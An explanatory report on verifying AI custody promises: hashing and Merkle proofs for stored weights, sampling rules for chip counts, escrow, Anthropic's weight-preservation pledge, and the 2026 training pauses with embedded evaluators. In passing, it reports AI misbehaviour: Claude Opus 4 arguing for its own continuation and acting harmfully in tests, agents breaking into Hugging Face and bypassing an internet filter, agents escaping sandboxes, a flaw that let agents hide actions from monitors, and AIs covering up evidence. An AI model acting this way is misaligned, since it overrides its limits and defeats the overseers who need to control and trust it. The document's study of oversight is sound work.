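# Verifying Voluntary Custody of AI Chips and Model Weights

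## What custody of chips and model weights means, and what can be checked

Custody of AI chips or model weights means holding them under stated limits on their use, movement, copying or deletion. An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs. Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that training adjusts. Anyone with the finished file and enough chips can run the model. Frozen weights are weights that someone still stores or serves to users but no longer trains. Under a custody arrangement, a company might promise to keep the weights of a model it has retired, and a government might agree to leave its chips idle or gather them in one building.

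The holder is the company or government that physically controls the chips or weights. The relying party is whoever depends on the holder keeping its promise, such as a rival state, a customer or the public. The verifier checks on the relying party's behalf whether the holder is keeping that promise. Technical papers often call the holder the "Prover", a term that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes from computer security.

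The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification loosely, as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, asks for information that settles "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has broken the rules. This stricter definition is more useful for custody, because almost any holder can produce some evidence that it kept its word.

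An arrangement is voluntary if the holder entered it by choice and can leave it without breaking a law. It is unaudited if no outsider with access to the chips, files or records checks it. A voluntary arrangement can still be audited. For example, under the "voluntary offer agreements" of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state lists eligible nuclear facilities and the agency chooses which of them to inspect.

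*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, separates unilateral methods, such as satellite images and espionage, from cooperative ones that need the holder's participation. It finds that unilateral methods are of limited use for computation, since states cannot reliably learn in detail what other states compute. So most of the checks that matter need the holder's permission, and a holder that leaves the voluntary arrangement can usually end them too. Its breakout time describes how much it could then do, and how fast.

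### Five claims inside a promise

A custody promise usually bundles several factual claims, and a check that settles one of them may leave the rest untouched:

1. The item is there.
2. It is unaltered.
3. The holder has declared everything it holds.
4. No other copy exists, with the holder or with anyone else (the sole-copy claim).
5. Nobody is using the item.

Which of these claims matters depends on what the company promised. If it pledged to preserve a model, the relying party needs to know that the file is there and unaltered, and extra copies help. A pledge to give up a model means very little unless the copy in custody is the only one. If the company pledged to keep chips idle, the verifier has to establish that nobody is using the declared chips and that there are no undeclared ones.

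The sole-copy claim is trivial for chips, because nobody can duplicate a chip by reading it. Weights can be copied, so for them the claim is separate from full declaration. A company could declare every model it has trained while a former employee or a thief has a second copy of one of them.

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with gaps between what a holder declares and what it has. The IAEA calls a declaration correct if its contents are true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. In 1993 the agency began a program to strengthen its checks on completeness, after undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in states that already had comprehensive inspection agreements. Completeness still takes longer to establish. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material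 had remained in peaceful use. For another 61 it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed.

Baker and colleagues point out that a set of checks is only about as strong as the weakest check, since a holder who means to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. Even a perfect count of declared chips provides little assurance if nobody has looked for undeclared chips in unlisted warehouses.

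### Why weights are harder to check than chips

Chips are scarce physical objects made in very few factories. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A verifier can count the chips in a building, and removing one lowers the count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech method in which inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. To find undeclared chips, they would follow the supply chain from the factory onward, which they think is more reliable than searching for secret data centers.

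Two facilities can pass the same material between them so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" and counters it with simultaneous inspections or random inspections at short notice. Recording each chip's serial number would guard against the same double counting in data centers.

Custody of weights is much harder to check than custody of chips, because weights can be copied. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one large drive. In a cost estimate, Baker and colleagues price a two-terabyte drive at $90. If the drive writes two gigabytes a second, the copy takes about 17 minutes. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who examines it afterwards will find no sign that it was copied.

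Cryptographers have studied a stricter form of the sole-copy problem, which is whether someone who received data can prove that they deleted it. In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, Broadbent and Islam (2019) write that this is clearly impossible with classical information (ordinary bits), because the recipient can always copy it first. *Proving Erasure* (2019) gives the same reason, that copying leaves no detectable sign, and *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) still starts from that impossibility.

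There are two known ways around it, and neither looks promising for a frontier model. One is to encode the data in quantum states, which nobody can copy in general. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) presents a method that would let a client with an ordinary computer upload data this way, but the server must still be a quantum computer. The guarantee also covers only data that the client protected from the start, and the weights of today's models have existed as ordinary files since training.

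The other way is to assume a limit on the holder's memory. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) notes that "proofs of secure erasure" achieve a limited kind of deletion under that assumption. Roughly, the verifier makes the holder fill its whole memory with fresh data, which leaves no room for the old. This could work for a small device of known capacity, but it is hard to see how anyone would establish the limit for a company that can buy another drive for $90.

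Access logs and sworn statements can still make a hidden copy less likely, as can security that keeps weights from leaving a data center. Scher and Thiergart consider such security a promising basis for monitoring how a model is used, but it does not affect copies made before it was installed.

### What audits, attestation and monitoring rest on

Auditors inspect records, sites and staff, and most of their evidence comes from comparisons. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, nuclear inspectors count fuel rods or containers, measure them, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records. The equivalent for chips would be to read serial numbers in a data hall and match them to purchase ledgers. The relying party has to trust that the auditors are competent and independent, and that they saw every room.

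Audits are weakest at checking what chips are used for. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium to tell reactor fuel from weapons material. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that in an AI data center they would find no physical traces that distinguish a permitted computation from a forbidden one. Interviews and whistleblowers can help, but this depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They are more likely to expose a secret training run on thousands of chips, which takes a sizeable staff, than the copying of a file of model weights, which one person can do.

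Attestation means that a chip produces a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. The chip signs with a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer builds into it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip a signature came from. A related feature, secure boot, is meant to ensure that the chip starts only with approved system software. The chip's vendor typically decides which software is approved.

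The evidence is a valid signature, so anyone relying on it has to trust the manufacturer and the physical protection of the signing key. Anyone who extracts the key can make signatures elsewhere, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a chip's reported location could then be faked. Baker and colleagues see reasons to expect that attackers could break current versions of these security features. Even a perfect attestation covers only the chips that take part, so it would not reveal a chip in an unlisted warehouse.

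Hardware monitoring measures chips or their surroundings, for example power draw, network traffic or location. Anyone relying on the readings must trust whoever built, installed and guards the instruments, and accept the reasoning that leads from the readings to a conclusion. That reasoning is simple when the claim is that chips are switched off, because chips without power cannot train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, uses this check as a fallback when inspectors cannot otherwise rule out forbidden work. The holder must then power off the chips, and inspectors or approved devices must keep confirming that they stay off.

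It is much harder to infer what running chips are doing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that add-on power and bandwidth meters cannot show what a computation is doing, and Baker and colleagues expect that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error. Meters on chips are of almost no use for checking weights in storage.

Harack and colleagues consider every verification tool imperfect and recommend combining tools that cover each other's weaknesses. This seems workable for chips, since counting them can confirm that they are present, attestation can confirm their identity and software, and a power meter can show whether they are idle, but no such combination would prove that a set of weights has no second copy.

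### What a hash proves

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. One common method produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. A verifier can record the hash of a model's weights on the day of the promise, recompute it a year later, and compare the two. If they match, the weights are the same down to the last bit, provided that the verifier hashed the right file to begin with. In principle two different files can share a hash, but no practical attacker could find such a pair.

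Every perfect copy of a file has the same hash, so a match never shows that the file is the only copy. A hash that the holder merely reports also doesn't show that the file still exists, because the holder could save the 32-byte hash and delete the two-terabyte file. To confirm that the holder still has the file, the verifier has to watch the computation or ask a question whose answer the holder could not have prepared.

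In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues present a way to check that a storage company still has a file. Before handing over the file, its owner divides it into blocks and computes a tag for each one. The company stores the blocks and the tags. Later the owner picks some blocks at random, and the company combines them and their tags into one short reply, which it cannot produce without having those blocks, unless it guesses them. The owner keeps only a small key, can repeat the test without limit, and never has to download the file. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) describes a stronger related method, called proofs of retrievability. These also show that the holder has enough data to recover the whole file.

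Both methods come from cloud storage, where the customer has the file before the provider does. But when a company promises to keep its own weights, no outsider has ever had them, so someone the relying party trusts would have to compute the tags once, on the company's premises, before the checks could begin.

### How many items to check

Inspectors will rarely test every item in a large stock, so they sample. Suppose that a share p of the items is missing or altered. One item picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p. If the verifier makes n independent picks, all of them are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one bad item is therefore

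1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1% and n at 300, (0.99)^300 is about 0.049, so the verifier catches the problem about 95% of the time. *Audita* (2019), a design for auditing stored files, arrives at the same 300 checks for 95%, and at 460 for 99%. The formula gives these minimum numbers of checks:

| Share missing or altered | 90% chance of detection | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
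| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula does not depend on the size of the stock. Ateniese and colleagues show that the odds of detection are slightly better if the verifier never picks the same item twice, so the formula gives a lower bound. It can mislead, though, because what a holder can do with diverted chips depends on their number, not their share of the stock. One percent of 100,000 chips is 1,000 chips, and one percent of a million is 10,000. Baker and colleagues count thousands of high-end chips running for months as large-scale AI development. Inspectors need about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of detecting that 1,000 chips are missing from a million.

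Sampling is impractical for detecting very small losses. If one chip out of 100,000 is missing, inspectors must check 95,000 to have a 95% chance of noticing. Spot checks of stored files have the same weakness, so Ateniese and colleagues add error-correcting data that lets the owner repair any loss too small for the checks to catch. This suits a promise to preserve weights, but a hash of the whole file is a better way to show that nobody has changed a single number.

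The formula also assumes that an inspector who picks a bad item will recognize it. The IAEA treats the chance of recognizing it as a separate probability. If a dummy chip passes inspection half the time, the inspector needs about 600 checks instead of the 299 in the table. The picks must be random as well, and the holder must not learn them early enough to move good items into place.

All of these numbers apply only to the list that the holder wrote. If the holder declares 100,000 chips and keeps another 20,000 in an unlisted building, inspectors picking at random from the list cannot select any of the 20,000, and their result would be the same if that building didn't exist.

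## Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of retired models

A promise to preserve weights is probably the easiest custody promise to check, because nobody has to prove that no other copies exist. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on November 4, 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The promise also covers every model it deploys for "significant internal use" from that date on.

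Anthropic called this a small and low-cost first step, which seems right, since a model's weights can fit on a single drive. Keeping a model available to users is more expensive, and that cost grows roughly in line with the number of models on offer, so the company continues to retire old models, taking them out of service.

Anthropic gave four reasons for softening these retirements. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers want old models for comparison. The other two reasons are more contentious. Anthropic hopes models will behave better if retirement is less final. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and it turned to harmful behavior when the testers left it no other option. Anthropic also thinks, "most speculatively", that models might have experiences or preferences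 that matter morally.

One can support the promise without accepting all four arguments for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who fully supports archiving weights but dismisses the welfare argument as science fiction. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, takes the welfare argument seriously but rejects the argument about behavior. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should not have deployed that AI.

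The reasons for keeping the weights also require different things. A researcher needs an unaltered copy that still runs, while a user who misses a model needs access to it, which Anthropic did not promise. Anthropic promised to interview each model before retirement and to keep the transcripts with the weights, but it did not promise to act on any preferences the model expressed. It also did not specify how many copies it would keep, whether it would keep the software needed to run them, or who decides which internal use is "significant".

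Anthropic has since restated the promise in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values it wants its models to have. This version makes an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights, and adds that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist. Anthropic has not added either change to the original announcement.

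### Claude Opus 3 and the models retired since

Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, and did more than it had promised. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model in Anthropic's app, and developers can request access through its programming interface (API). In its retirement interviews, the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic reviews the essays before posting them but does not edit them.

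Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models. Its list of retirements, *Model deprecations*, shows seven more between February and November 2026, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Requests to these models now fail on Anthropic's own platforms. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude services they run, so a model may remain available longer there.

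Some critics think keeping the weights does not address the main problem. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, objects to the way companies retire models and claims that many older Claude models are strongly averse to it. The news site The Decoder, in *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, reports the opposite complaint, that treating a model as having preferences encourages vulnerable people to see consciousness in chatbots.

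OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a looser promise about six months before Anthropic's. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT starting on April 30, 2025, as Windows Central reported in *Sam Altman says GPT-4 "kind of sucks" as OpenAI discontinues its model*. In a farewell post quoted by LatestLY, Altman wrote that the company would keep the weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians. He was referring only to GPT-4 and didn't say how long OpenAI would keep the weights. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the company would keep or delete the weights of a later model, GPT-4o. Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

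The announcement, the Opus 3 update, the constitution and the list of retirements don't mention any outside audit of Anthropic's promise. The list's "auditing" section explains how customers can find out which models their software uses. For now, the public evidence that the retired weights still exist is Anthropic's word and the fact that Opus 3 still responds to prompts.

### Checking that the file is still there

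The easiest step would be for Anthropic to publish a hash of the weights on the day it retires a model. This would commit the company to one particular file but would not show that the file still exists.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets a verifier test for that without receiving the whole file. Anthropic would build it as follows:

1. Cut the file into small blocks of equal size and compute a hash of each block.
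2. Join the hashes in pairs and compute a hash of each pair.
3. Repeat the second step on the results until a single hash, called the root, is left, and publish it.

Later, a verifier picks a block at random. Anthropic sends the block, along with the one neighboring hash needed at each level of the tree. The verifier hashes the block, joins the result with the first neighbor, hashes again, and continues to the top. The final value will match the published root only if every bit of the block is unchanged. Anthropic could not cheat by keeping only the hashes, since the verifier asks for the block itself.

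A two-terabyte file cut into blocks of 4,096 bytes has about 490 million blocks and a tree of 29 levels, so each answer contains the block and 29 neighboring hashes of 32 bytes, which add 928 bytes. A test of 300 blocks needs about 1.5 megabytes and reveals less than a millionth of the weights. By the sampling rule in the previous section, it would have about a 95% chance of exposing the loss of 1% of the file.

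Anthropic could build a Merkle tree alone, whereas the tags that Ateniese and colleagues designed need a trusted outsider to set them up. Anyone who knew the tree's root could check the answers.

Random tests are poor at catching very small losses, so a verifier who is allowed into the data center should hash the entire file instead. The tree is mainly useful for remote checks, which are easy enough to repeat every month. They need repeating because passing a check only shows that Anthropic could produce the data on that day.

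Neither method shows that the file was the right one to begin with. Anthropic could publish the root of a file of random numbers and pass every test, as long as it kept that file. If Anthropic encrypted the stored weights, as a careful company would, and then lost the key, the encrypted file would still match its root but nobody could run the model.

### Checking that the model still works

Both problems call for loading the model and comparing its answers with those recorded while it was in service. Outsiders can record answers from any public model before it is retired. The test questions should stay secret until the day of the check, because otherwise the company could store the expected answers instead of the weights.

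The answers will rarely match word for word, even if the weights are identical. One reason is that the software deliberately adds randomness. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software then picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the software always picks the most likely option. But Anthropic's API rejects any change to this setting on recent models, and the version dated October 21, 2026, removes it for every model, so outsiders who record the answers of a current Claude model can't switch the randomness off.

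They can still compare frequencies. If a model answered "yes" to some question 60% of the time before retirement, 1,000 repeats with the same model should give a "yes" rate between about 57% and 63% in 95 cases out of 100. A rate of 50% would be strong evidence that something had changed, and many such questions together would make a fairly sensitive test.

The other reason is rounding, which remains even at zero temperature. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. It would compute 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right as 100, since each 0.4 disappears in rounding. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round that to 101. The order can vary with the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chip handles at once. When two words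 are almost equally likely, even a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

A verifier on Anthropic's premises could avoid most of this if Anthropic had recorded the model's probabilities for some fixed texts before retirement. The verifier could feed the same texts to the reloaded model and check that the new probabilities agree within a small margin. This comparison involves no random choice of words, so only rounding differences remain.

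A pass would show that Anthropic has a working model that behaves like the retired one, but not that every weight is the same, since a compressed or very lightly retrained version might also pass. The verifier would do best to hash the file, watch staff load the model from that file, and then test the model's answers, all in one visit. The first visit would ideally be shortly before retirement, when the verifier can also compare the model with the one the public is using.

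Outsiders can partly test the promise for Opus 3 without a visit. A subscriber who saved some of its answers in 2024 could ask the same questions again and compare the answers, although this would not show whether Anthropic has a separate archive copy. To test any of the seven models retired since Opus 3, outsiders would need Anthropic's cooperation or a cloud provider that still offers the model.

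None of these checks can show whether anyone has used or copied the weights, because running a model or copying its file leaves the file unchanged. This gap is minor here, since Anthropic did not promise to leave the models unused or to keep only one copy. It would be serious if Anthropic had promised to put a model permanently out of use.

### Leaving a copy with someone else

If a check finds that the weights are gone, they cannot be recovered unless there is another copy. Software companies have long used escrow to deal with a similar risk, that a supplier will go out of business and leave nobody able to maintain a program its customer depends on. The supplier deposits the source code with a third party, the escrow agent, under a contract that lists the events in which the agent must give the code to the customer. Some customers also pay the agent to build the program from the deposit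 to make sure that nothing is missing.

To escrow a model, Anthropic would have to deposit the weights, the code that runs them and a description of the hardware needed. It could encrypt the deposit and split the keys among several parties so that none could open it alone. Choosing who should receive the deposit is harder, because there is no single customer. A university, a national archive or a government institute might be suitable if it could afford to protect the weights and eventually run them.

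Anthropic could hand over the weights without publishing them. Some people responded to its announcement by asking for the weights to be made public, which Mowshowitz considers unreasonable because the weights contain trade secrets. He suggests that Anthropic commit to having others take custody if the company ends, until the weights are safe to release. Anthropic partly makes this commitment in its constitution, but it promises only to try and doesn't name a successor.

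The original promise covers insolvency least well. The weights would be among the company's assets, and whoever managed the bankruptcy would have to put creditors ahead of preserving the models. US courts often refuse to enforce terms that take effect merely because a company has gone bankrupt, so a missed storage check would probably be a safer trigger for an escrow clause than the bankruptcy itself.

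This does not look imminent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's reading of the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, but its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. The company warned in the filing that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

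An acquisition is less clear-cut. If Anthropic became a subsidiary, the company and its promise would still exist under new owners. If the buyer absorbed Anthropic completely, its "lifetime" would arguably be over, even though the weights were safe. An immediate handover after a sale would make little sense. The contract could instead give the buyer, say, 90 days to adopt the promise, and let the agent pass the deposit to the chosen successor only if the buyer refused.

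Anthropic could also change its mind. The promise is a public statement that gives outsiders no right to enforce it. Escrow would help most against this risk, provided Anthropic could not withdraw the deposit on its own and had to give notice before deleting anything. The company's leadership may change even without a sale. Mowshowitz reads the filing as leaving the founders largely in control through a special share until enough of them leave, when control passes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. A deposit made now would also bind future leaders.

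### Whether an extra copy is worth the risk

The obvious objection is that thieves can steal any copy. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned investors that hackers working for states, or its own staff, might get at its models, and that someone could take a job there under a false identity to do so.

Each extra copy of the weights makes losing the model less likely but theft more likely. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance per year of being stolen and a 1% chance of being lost, all independently. Adding a second copy raises the risk that a thief gets at least one from 1% to 1.99%, and lowers the risk of losing every copy from 1% to 0.01%. A third copy raises the risk of theft to 2.97%, while the risk of total loss was already very small. On these invented numbers, a second copy is well worth having and a third is not. The second should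 be outside the company, since one decision by management could delete every copy inside it.

The risk from an escrow copy is probably lower than this suggests. A model in service sits on many connected servers, whereas an escrow agent could keep an encrypted drive offline in a vault, and a thief would need the keys as well as the drive. A retired model is also usually a less attractive target than the company's newest one.

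That last point fails if the old model is itself dangerous. Haggstrom imagines that Anthropic discovers, after release, that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI could smuggle them out. He concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case, and that it shouldn't have made the promise if the case is plausible. Anthropic's constitution, published about two months after the promise, makes an exception for "extreme cases". This may allow deletion, although Anthropic's only example is a legal requirement.

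A reader's comment under Haggstrom's essay proposes a compromise in which the dangerous model is held offline in a maximum-security facility, studied there by safety researchers for a limited time, and then deleted. An escrow contract could set a deletion date and require the agent to destroy its copy earlier if Anthropic and an independent safety body both ask. The agent could not prove that it had destroyed its copy, so this would work only if Anthropic and the safety body both trusted the agent.

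## Training pauses and withheld models at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic promised to keep its old models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also said they were pausing training or withholding newer models from release. A hash or a test of a model's answers does little to verify claims about pauses or withheld releases, because the relying party already assumes the company has the weights and wants to know what the company is doing with them.

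The first pauses followed a July incident in which AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the pauses interrupted reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks and software adjusts the model's weights to make successful behavior more likely. The model practices in "environments", such as a simulated computer with a programming task.

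### The pauses of August and September

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in RL training of its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause in the past tense and gives no start date, so outsiders apparently learned of it only when it was over or nearly over. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned RL run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it restarted the largest run on August 28.

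Anthropic then published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on August 31. The company had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

OpenAI began its widest pause on September 20. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), an agent in a training run had bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" (running trained models with tools) for its most capable models.

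This pause has ended. OpenAI said it resumed RL training and internal inference on October 1, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But it did not announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on the September statement would have thought the pause was still in force.

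OpenAI used the pause to make repairs. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before restarting. The public evidence for the pause and the repairs is mostly OpenAI's own account.

This kind of pause has almost no breakout time, because the company keeps its chips, staff and saved weights and can restart about as fast as its engineers can launch the training job.

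### Not releasing, not training and not using a model

A company that withholds a model from the public may still be training it, and its staff may be using it every day. For example, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

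OpenAI probably kept the weights, since it would need them to fix the model and shelving a release doesn't oblige it to delete them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has trained the model further or lets its staff use it. The restart on October 1 covered "our frontier models", which could include GPT-6.1 Astra.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has released a model to the public, because it would appear in the app or the API. They might not notice if a few customers had private access. A promise not to release a model mainly protects against misuse by customers, but OpenAI says the activity in the July attack came from "Internal Model 1", a research model it never intended to release.

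Outsiders had little beyond the companies' statements to show that the promise not to train was being kept. A data center's electricity use would not show whether a training run had been paused, because the freed chips can start on other work, and OpenAI said it was continuing smaller training runs.

An investigation at Anthropic showed how much training the public can miss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR listed three unreleased models whose training had finished in July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic broke no promise by training them, since it had paused only some environments. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12 urging the industry to slow down, and readers could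 easily have assumed the company was training less than it was.

A promise not to use a model internally is the hardest kind to check from outside. One researcher with a few chips could break it without customers or neighbors noticing. Anthropic's staff told METR in informal polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence of faster research. The answers are much better evidence that employees were using an unreleased model.

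OpenAI's September pause was unusual because it covered both training and some internal use. The internal part applied to inference with tools, so staff could presumably still chat with a model without tools.

### What an embedded evaluator could check

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Neither company had announced such an arrangement at the time of the pauses. OpenAI had hosted a pilot from July 21 to August 11, with one researcher each from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but were always escorted on site and used devices that never left the building. They may well have been there during part of the two-week pause, but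 their task was to test how OpenAI monitors its agents.

An evaluator checking a pause would probably start with the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips. Its log typically records who started each job, how many chips it used, and when it began and ended. If a company has paused a training run, no job in the log should continue that run after the stated date. Because engineers can give a job any name, the evaluator would also have to open a random sample of jobs and look at the code and weights they loaded.

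Compute accounts can expose jobs that are missing from the log. Suppose a company with 10,000 chips pauses a run for 14 days, during which the chips have 3.36 million chip-hours available. If the logged jobs and recorded idle time add up to only 3 million, then 360,000 chip-hours are unexplained, enough to run about 1,070 chips for the full 14 days. The evaluator would also need the invoices from cloud providers, because these totals would not include a run on rented chips.

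Access records for the stored weights are more useful for checking internal use. Chips cannot run a model until its weights are loaded into their memory, so the storage system should record a read when a server first loads them. A server that loaded the model before the pause could keep running it without another read, so the evaluator would also have to confirm that the company had shut down every such server. Training also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during a run. A checkpoint of the paused model dated in the middle of the pause would suggest that training had continued.

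All these records come from the company under examination. If the company copied its logs every day to a machine that the evaluator controls, it could not edit those copies later, though it could still write false entries. A newer concern is that the AI models could make the records unreliable. METR's *Updates* includes an October warning that AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and the pilot at OpenAI found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The company's managers might therefore believe that a pause was in effect when its AI agents had broken it.

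Private interviews with staff could reveal things missing from the logs, such as a second cluster or a job run under a false name. Interviews are less likely to reveal that a single researcher used a withheld model.

Some evaluators already want much of this material for other reasons. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that outsiders should routinely assess training runs by examining checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. If dated, these records would also show when the training took place.

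### The access that evaluators received

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic comparing the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose its regulator or end the examination.

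METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will test four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. METR will look for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training runs. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to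 ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI differ most on conversations with staff:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Material | Internal systems, about as Anthropic's risk teams see them | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
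| Talks with staff | Employees can share information much as with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, defined in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
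| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

Neither company has asked an evaluator to verify a pause. METR's work on the RL run at OpenAI comes closest, since it includes sampling the run's checkpoints and training records. It is unclear whether METR's access at Anthropic includes scheduler logs.

On September 29, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors that nobody can enforce in court. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said that the signatories had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 (CNA, 2026). They are also to announce by that date a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum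 internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

These deadlines concern model safety in general and do not mention paused training or stored weights. An auditor could still check a pause if its contract included that task, but each company will hire its own auditor.

### Whether the access is enough

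The findings METR published on November 5, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's data, are the best evidence that embedded evaluation can work, although Anthropic says this project was separate from its embedded evaluator program. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it is hard to see how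 outsiders could have reached these findings without its cooperation.

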